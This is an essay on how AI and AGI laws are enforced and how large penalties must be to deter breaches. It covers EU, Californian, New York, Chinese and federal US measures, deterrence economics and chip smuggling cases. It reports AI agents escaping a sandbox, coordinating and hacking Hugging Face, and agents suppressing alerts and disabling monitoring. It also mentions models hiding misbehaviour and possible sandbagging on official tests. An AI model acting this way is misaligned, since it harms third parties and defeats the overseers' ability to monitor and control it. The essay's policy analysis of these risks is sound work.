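### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act sets the largest fines of any AI law in force. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect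 the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The signatories agreed, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

The Commission's AI Office monitors developers and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model directly, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or refuses to give information or access, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. The Act's higher ceiling of 7% applies only to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, and these do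 not include building an AGI.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any frontier developer yet. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act's research exemptions matter more for AGI than the size of its fines. One covers models developed solely for scientific research, and another covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission reads the second fairly narrowly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, so a company that plans to sell a risky model has to assess the dangers during training.

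But Halden, the imaginary AI company, might train an AGI and use it only for more AI research. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission might reply that the research feeds into Halden's products, but Halden would have a respectable argument. The most dangerous use of an AGI might therefore fall outside the strictest law in force.

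### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

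The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can break the law by failing to file a report, making a misleading statement about risk, or ignoring its own framework. Because the company writes the framework, it largely decides which safety failures the state can punish.

SB 53 covers internal use better than the European rules do. Every few months, a large developer must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But officials cannot order a company to stop, even if its summary is alarming.

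New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar, except that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had voted for $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated the figures down.

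Massachusetts could go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the state senate voted for this in July as part of an economic development bill. The house's version of the bill leaves the requirement out, and the bill will lapse if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

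The compute threshold in state laws is already a problem. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so SB 53's duties may not apply to several of the best models in the world. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more of them.

### China's control of its own developers

Chinese rules concentrate on AI services offered to the public. Under the government's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers a service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would therefore do little to deter a Chinese developer from building an AGI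 that it kept to itself.

Research ethics rules from 2023 regulate research more directly. A team that wants to develop a highly autonomous decision-making system needs an additional expert review if the system could endanger safety or health. An ethics committee could use this rule to question an AGI project, but the rule was not written for AGI and sets no limit on capability.

The penalties in Chinese law are modest. Officials can warn a company, order it to correct a fault or suspend its service. Since January 2026 the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious security failures. The government's power goes beyond these penalties, because officials can also stop a company informally. In 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start. The Chinese government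 could probably stop AGI research faster than the American government could, even without a suitable statute.

| Law | Who monitors | What triggers a penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | The Commission's AI Office | Breaking a duty, or refusing information or access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Missing reports, misleading statements, or ignoring the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
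| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI rules and Cybersecurity Law | Cyberspace Administration | Skipping the security assessment; serious security failures | Suspension of the service; 10 million yuan |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known enforcement case so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security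 flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

METR, an evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The criminal law is hard to apply to the break-in. A person who hacked into Hugging Face could go to prison under the main federal computer crime law, but prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to get in without permission. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in.

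SB 53 does not fit the case well either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or if the model deceives its developer to evade controls. California might have been able to use the deception provision, but even then it could have sought only $1 million per violation.

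On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The claims that Boone describes rest on much older and more general ideas. One claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without proper safeguards, which could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. The other is that OpenAI deceptively promised safety and security while knowing that its models cheated on tasks, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

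Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from the risky ones. The claim for profits may not amount to much, since it is hard to show what profit a failed security test produced. An order to change practices could matter a great deal, because a company that disobeys a court risks punishment for contempt. A judge could also supervise OpenAI's testing for years, which no California official has the power to do under SB 53.

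The nuisance claim is risky because American courts disagree about what nuisance law covers. Several Californian counties and cities used it against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was poisonous, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. Two years later Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Lead paint and opioids had already hurt large numbers of people, whereas the agents broke into one company, so Bonta has to rely mostly on the harm a future incident could cause.

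Bonta also has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a poor legal defence, because a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. An American appeals court gave that reason in 1932 when it held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. OpenAI's reply may even help Bonta, because a problem that every major laboratory has identified is foreseeable.

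The lawsuit may lead other developers to publish less, because some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. These include an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California could reduce this risk by asking for lighter remedies where a company has reported a problem promptly.

### Reviews and auditors for the White House

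The Trump administration resisted AI regulation in its first year and, CSIS notes, actively opposed the states' efforts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in its stance to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Shortly before 4 June, Trump signed an executive order for federal agencies to review new frontier models that developers volunteer, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

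The reviews have since become harder to refuse. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. A president cannot create a fine or crime by decree and must rely on powers in existing statutes. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump cancelled that order on returning to office. The government can also put pressure on companies through contracts and export licences. Most developers will probably comply to avoid a quarrel with the White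 House, but the next president could drop the demand as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would strengthen federal oversight of AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who evaluates the models and how early.

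The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the bills. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

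The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would have helped Hugging Face, which under ordinary negligence law would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, even though OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what Representative Greg Casar wants from his "skinny bill".

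A limit on growth in capabilities would be hard to enforce because someone would have to measure them. Benchmarks cover only some abilities, and a company near its limit could train a model to score badly on the official tests and recover the ability later. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely than outsiders to notice this. Limits on resources are easier to check, but as algorithms improve, the same resources produce more capable models.

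Hashim and colleagues point out that timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 15 in that time.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that barred companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. A company would have to satisfy the government first, whereas under most laws the government has to find and prove a violation. Releasing a model without approval would also be a much clearer breach than failing to manage a risk properly. But approval at release would come too late to prevent anything that happens inside the company beforehand.

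The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding and contains no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, published in June. Under that draft, auditors licensed by CAISI would look for critical safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found, or broke any other rule, would face a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

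Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations rather than government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a good reason to prefer the government, which is that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a public team could test all of their models, perhaps faster and more independently than an auditing industry that does not yet exist. A private auditor also has a motive to please the company that hires it, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. The Institute also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency behind it, which applies to either method, and that CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model.

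The June draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought the override made an otherwise good bill worse than no bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that three leading senators were still discussing a bill in September that would override state laws and give developers a duty of care. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, which matters particularly to California because a weak federal law could otherwise have overridden its proposals.

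Congress is very unlikely to pass any of the three before its term ends in January. Democrats will have more power in the new Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill. Maloy is the only Republican who backs any of the current versions.

### California's speed limits

The bills of 7 December have better prospects. Bonta is sponsoring two of them, the speaker of the state assembly is a co-author of one, and both the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, support new AI rules.

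AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is the milder of Bonta's two bills. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of both bills, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which should bring Anthropic's recent models back under the law. It would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right and provide for emergency shutdowns.

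SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is much more ambitious. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Five laboratories would qualify now, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Qualifying developers would have to send the state a safety report every month and have it independently verified.

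Two limits on pace would begin on 1 April 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first would cap the share of a company's compute that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap every quarter. The second would bar a company from using a model to automate AI research for a set period after the company last changed it. During that period, the company could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety work.

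A licensing law like MONITOR lets a company experiment with a new model but requires permission to sell it, whereas SB 27 lets the company sell the model but makes it wait before using it to build the next one. SB 27's delay better addresses the danger of a runaway AGI project, and it burdens the public less because customers get the new model without waiting.

Each of the limits has a loophole. A cap on the share of compute used for research would let a company do more research by buying more chips. If the cap were 30% and Halden had 100,000 chips, it could use 30,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve more customers, it could legally use 60,000. The cap would restrain a company with few customers far more than one that already sells AI to a billion people. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps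 on a share of compute. The state could add an absolute limit, and Mowshowitz thinks the bill leaves room for limits on speed and capability as well.

The delay would not stop Halden's customers. A start-up that spent less than $1 billion a year could rent Halden's new model and use it for AI research from the first day. Its limited supply of chips would slow its research, but it could publish the results or sell them to Halden.

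Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could slow AI development meaningfully. They advised one of the groups sponsoring the bill, so they are not neutral. Mowshowitz also supports it, but says he would not have endorsed something like it a year ago because he feared the state would apply it badly. He changed his mind because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Someone who expects self-improving AI in ten years would have good reason to want a more careful law.

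A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, apparently the "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence" in the package that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes. Like Casar, its sponsors would have trouble deciding when AI counts as improving itself, because people at every frontier laboratory already use AI to write code and plan experiments. Another bill would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). That would fill the gap in criminal law that the Hugging Face case exposed, though a fair version would have to require some fault by the developer.

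The April date may be optimistic. A Californian law normally takes effect the January after it passes, unless two thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. The companies could also sue, arguing that one state should not control a national industry. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. That decision helps California set conditions on what companies sell there, but is less help in controlling research, which OpenAI could try to move to Texas.

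### What reaches research inside a company

| Measure | Research and training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, if the company plans to sell the model | Largely exempt | Testing, incident reports, possible withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | No limits | Regular risk summaries | A published report on each model |
| China's rules | Ethics review of some projects | Exempt from the generative AI rules | Security assessment and registration |
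| SAFE AI Act draft | Possible limits on growth and resources | Government tests first | Government tests first, with power to block |
| California SB 27 | Cap on the share of compute | Delay before a new model can do AI research | Allowed during the delay |

Only the two proposals at the bottom would slow research down. They would do so without requiring anyone to decide which ideas are illegal, the hardest part of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. An official enforcing SB 27 would count chips and hours, without having to judge whether an experiment brought superintelligence closer. Courts should also find a limit on compute easier to accept than a ban on publishing algorithms, for the reasons that apply to training caps in general.

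Neither proposal controls what researchers know, which is a drawback of their simplicity. An engineer at Halden could find a much cheaper way to train models while staying well within the cap, then leave and use it at a start-up. SB 27 would not apply to the start-up until it had spent $1 billion in a year, and by then it might already have built what the law was meant to delay.

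## How large a penalty would have to be

To deter a company from breaking an AGI ban, a fine would usually have to be several times what the company hoped to gain. If a forbidden project would earn $10 billion and the chance of punishment were one in four, the fine would have to be at least $40 billion. European law would allow a fine of only $1.2 billion on a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion. Longer prison terms would help less than their length suggests. Governments would deter more violations by catching more offenders and confiscating their gains.

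### Paying for the harm or giving up the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed the theory in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). If g is the offender's gain, h the harm to other people, p the probability of punishment and f the penalty, then the expected penalty is p × f.

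If a government wants offenders to bear the harm they cause, the expected penalty must equal that harm. The fine f is then h/p, where h is the harm and p is the probability of punishment. If a chemical spill does $1 million of damage and officials punish one spill in four, the fine should be $4 million. A factory that gains more than $1 million from a spill will still go ahead, and most economists accept this because the gain exceeds the damage.

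A government can instead aim to stop the act altogether. The expected penalty must then be at least as large as the gain, so f must be at least g/p, regardless of how much harm the act does.

Penalties that make the offender pay for the harm suit activities that society wants to continue, such as selling AI agents that are useful but sometimes break things. A complete ban on AGI calls for penalties that stop the act, because lawmakers have decided that nobody should engage in it even if they pay for the harm. A cap on training compute is a harder case, because a company that slightly exceeds it to finish a medical model might do more good than harm. Making that company pay for the risk could be enough.

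Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in 1994 that penalties based on the gain leave little room for error. If a court slightly underestimates the gain, the offender still profits from an act that may do enormous damage. For this reason they generally preferred to base penalties on harm, but nobody can measure the harm from AGI research. Suppose a life is worth $1 million, a deliberately low figure. The deaths of 8 billion people would then cost $8,000 trillion. A project with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would do $800 billion of expected harm, and at p = 0.25 the fine should be $3.2 trillion. If the chance were one in 10 million, the fine should be $3.2 billion.

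AI experts disagree about the danger by at least that much. A legislature that wants developers to obey a ban should therefore base the penalty on the gain from breaking it, which it can at least estimate from investors' forecasts, and add a wide margin.

### What Halden would have to pay

The probability of punishment is lower than the probability of detection, because a case can still fail at several points after detection. Suppose officials have a 70% chance of discovering a forbidden project at Halden, the imaginary AI company. If they discover it, prosecutors have a 60% chance of bringing charges, and if they do, a 60% chance of winning. The probability of punishment is therefore about 25%.

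That is a plausible figure for corporate crime. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies are detected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for frauds that Andersen had missed.

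If Halden expects to gain $10 billion, the fine must be at least $10 billion divided by 0.25, or $40 billion. If Halden's turnover is $40 billion, a cap of 3%, like the one in the EU AI Act, limits the fine to $1.2 billion. The expected penalty is then $0.3 billion, or 3% of the gain. Better detection would not make this fine a deterrent, because Halden would still come out $8.8 billion ahead if punishment were certain.

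The size of the fine needed depends heavily on politics. If the government saw Halden as a national asset and the chance of charges fell to 10%, p would drop to about 0.04, and the fine would have to be nearly $240 billion.

These calculations assume that Halden's managers care only about the average outcome. A smaller fine might deter a cautious board that feared losing the company. Founders who have staked their careers on AGI would probably need a larger one to deter them, because they have already shown that they like to gamble on unlikely outcomes.

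### A researcher's sentence

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Suppose a secret project offers an engineer the same amount each year for three years, and the engineer's best lawful job pays $300,000 a year. The engineer would earn $3.6 million more by taking the illegal job.

To compare this with prison, the engineer has to put a value on a year of freedom. If that value is $1 million, including lost pay, and the chance of punishment (p) is 25%, the sentence must be at least 14.4 years. A 20-year sentence would be enough as long as the chance of punishment was at least 18%.

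But most people care less about distant losses, including the later years of a long sentence. If the engineer discounts each further year by about 10%, a 20-year sentence counts only as much as 8.5 years would without discounting. The chance of punishment would then have to be at least 42%. Doubling the sentence to 40 years would lower that minimum only to 37%, whereas doubling the chance of punishment always doubles the expected penalty.

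The calculation gives implausibly long sentences for the few researchers who earn far more. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. At p = 0.25, and with a year of freedom valued at $1 million, deterring someone with that offer would take a sentence of about a thousand years. The sentence needed is surely much shorter, since someone that rich would value freedom more highly and could not enjoy the money in prison. Even so, a court would deter such people better by also confiscating their pay than by adding years to the sentence.

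### Why fines run out

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so raising a fine above that amount gives it no further financial reason to comply. A start-up with $2 billion in assets loses $2 billion whether the fine is $2 billion or $40 billion. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the prospect of a lawsuit likewise gives a company no financial reason to avoid the part of a harm that exceeds its resources.

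Very large companies can pay very large sums. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP about $65 billion in clean-up, compensation and penalties, and BP survived. A $40 billion fine might therefore deter Alphabet, but it would do much less to deter a small company that rents its chips and has few assets to lose.

Owners and employees can also cash out before a company is fined. Members of the Sackler family withdrew around $11 billion from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in the years before lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy in 2019. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. That sale was lawful, but if a court later dissolved the company or ruined it with a fine, the sellers would keep the money unless a statute let the government reclaim it.

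Judges may also refuse to impose such fines. The American constitution forbids excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a punitive forfeiture must not be grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. A judge might think $40 billion grossly disproportionate for a training run that had hurt nobody, even if a smaller sum would not deter the next company.

The possible prize from AGI is also much larger than $10 billion. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes it as a significant fraction of the world's annual output of $100 trillion. If Halden thought it had a 10% chance of capturing 1% of that output, its expected gain would be $100 billion for each year it kept its position. At p = 0.25, the penalty needed to deter it would be $400 billion for each of those years.

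Halden would also discount the penalty because it would apply only in some outcomes. If Halden built a superintelligence that obeyed it, a court might be unable to collect the fine, and if the superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no court. The penalty therefore matters only if the project fails harmlessly or the authorities stop it in time, and a company that is sure of success will give little thought to either.

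Some offenders would not be motivated by money. Several leading AI companies began partly from the belief that careful people should build AGI before careless people do. Someone who sincerely believes this may think that breaking the law will save billions of lives, which would outweigh 20 years in prison or a fine of any size. A government would have to change such a person's mind or physically stop the project.

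### Something left to lose

Setting the maximum penalty for every breach can leave developers with no extra reason to avoid worse breaches, though lawmakers may be tempted to do it if ordinary penalties are too small. As the economist George Stigler explained in 1970, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the effect of punishing worse offences more heavily.

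Suppose the penalty for any breach of an AI ban were 20 years in prison for the managers and forced dissolution for the company. Halden's managers discover a training run has gone slightly over the limit. If they stop and confess, they face the same punishment as they would for finishing the model, misleading the inspectors and hiding copies of the weights abroad. They might well decide to continue, because a finished AGI could be the only thing powerful enough to protect them from punishment.

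California's 1994 "three strikes" law produced evidence of this effect. Under the original law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent crimes faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a fairly minor one. In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, Radha Iyengar (2008) found that offenders facing a third strike became 28% less likely to take part in crime. But the probability that they committed a violent crime rose by nine percentage points, apparently because violence no longer made the sentence much worse.

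So the severe penalty deterred people, but it also made some of the remaining crimes more serious. That would be a bad trade-off for AGI, where one very bad breach could do more damage than a thousand small ones.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making the penalty rise with each day that a forbidden run continues, so that stopping sooner is always better. A company that exceeded a limit by mistake and reported it promptly might lose only the model. The longest prison terms would then apply to people who defied an order to stop or smuggled weights out of the authorities' reach. The penalty for obstructing an inspector should be nearly as severe as the penalty for the crime it conceals, and the American chemical weapons law is flawed because its penalty for obstruction is too light.

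Lower penalties for small breaches will deter fewer of them, but the government can make up for that by detecting small breaches more often.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, the chance of punishment (p) and the size of the penalty (f) are interchangeable. Halving p and doubling f leaves the expected penalty the same and saves money on police. The evidence suggests that offenders do not respond to the two changes equally.

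In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed several decades of research. He concluded that the certainty of punishment deters crime much more consistently than its severity, and that the important part of certainty is the chance of being caught. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents enough crime to justify the longer terms.

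The better studies use events that changed one factor but not the other. In 1994 a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, and the government posted police outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) compared streets in the capital. Car thefts fell by about 75% on blocks with a police guard but did not fall noticeably a few blocks away, where the penalty for stealing a car was the same.

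David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether more severe punishment deters crime by studying young offenders in Florida, who face much longer sentences from the day they turn 18. Offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday, when it should have dropped sharply if long sentences were a strong deterrent for them.

Quick, mild punishments have a more mixed record. A judge in Hawaii began giving people on probation a few days in jail every time they failed a drug test, instead of ignoring several failures and then sending them to prison for years. In a randomised trial of 493 people, 21% of those under the new rules were arrested again within a year, compared with 47% of the others. Four other American counties later tried the method on more than 1,500 people and found no overall improvement in arrests. The results may differ because the judge in Hawaii ran the programme unusually well.

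Research on companies largely agrees with Nagin's review. *What Works?*, by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016), combined the results of several dozen studies of corporate crime and found no reliable effect from punishment alone. Regular inspections that included advice looked more promising, and a mixture of measures reduced offending most consistently. Many of the studies had weak designs, and they mostly dealt with matters such as pollution and workplace safety, where the gains from breaking the law are tiny compared with the possible gains from AGI.

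California provides stronger evidence on inspections, because its workplace safety agency inspected some firms in dangerous industries at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) matched 409 of these firms with similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms.

AI researchers plan their careers years ahead, and they have more to lose than the car thieves and Florida teenagers in these studies, so a long sentence may deter them more than the studies imply. But they are also good at judging probabilities and would notice if the government never caught anyone.

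### The chip smugglers

American controls on exporting AI chips carry long maximum sentences, but violations are difficult to detect. Breaking the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar introduced. Four people charged in Tampa, Florida, in November 2025 each also faced up to 10 years for smuggling and 20 years for every count of money laundering, according to Fortune (2025).

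The Tampa group used a company called Janford Realtor, which had never handled any property. It sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China in two shipments, and law enforcement stopped two more. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reports that one man pleaded guilty in December 2026.

Other cases were far larger. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people charged between November 2025 and October 2026 in four cases involving chips and servers worth about $974 million. More than half of that comes from a case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men. Prosecutors say the three men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent $510 million of them on to China.

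Liaw denies the charges, but a broker in the case has pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. At the price Scher and colleagues used in 2025, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100 chips, a thousand times as many as their draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring.

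On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked this case to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. They accused Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, of arranging servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists Shao and one of the original defendants as fugitives. A long sentence does little to deter someone who can stay in a country that will not extradite them.

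*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a list of companies that should not receive its chips. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia found smuggling hard to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer". But suppliers can cut off a suspicious buyer on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs, so a law that required them to track their chips through several resales could raise p considerably.

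Some prison sentences for AI-related crimes have been short. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). That September, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, received a day less than a year for stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, and he must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

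These are only two prison sentences, and defendants in the largest cases could receive far longer ones. But a smuggler who expected a one-in-four chance of conviction, and a year in prison if convicted, would face an expected penalty of three months.

The chance of conviction is unknown, because prosecutors can only guess how many smugglers they miss. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China how many more schemes there were like one in Houston, where a businessman had bought thousands of Nvidia chips through a shell company.

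This shows that a long maximum sentence is not enough when the profits are high and the goods pass through several countries. There might still be even more smuggling without the 20-year maximum.

### Taking the gain and catching the offender

If the authorities confiscate the gain from every offender they catch, the fine can be smaller. An offender then keeps the gain only if nobody catches them, so the fine has to be at least (1 − p) × g/p. For a gain of $10 billion, the two formulas give these results.

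| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the offender keeps the gain | Fine needed if the authorities also take the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 75% | $13.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 90% | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Neither change is enough by itself. With both, a fine of $1.1 billion would deter Halden, and the European cap would allow that.

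Seizing chips and model weights is the most direct way to take away the gain, and unlike a fine, it also stops the work. Officials can often seize property well before a trial, and in the Houston case they took more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the Department of Justice. Weights are harder to seize than chips because the company may have hidden a copy, so an early raid is much more effective than a late one. If officials take the chips before a training run finishes, Halden has spent the money without getting AGI.

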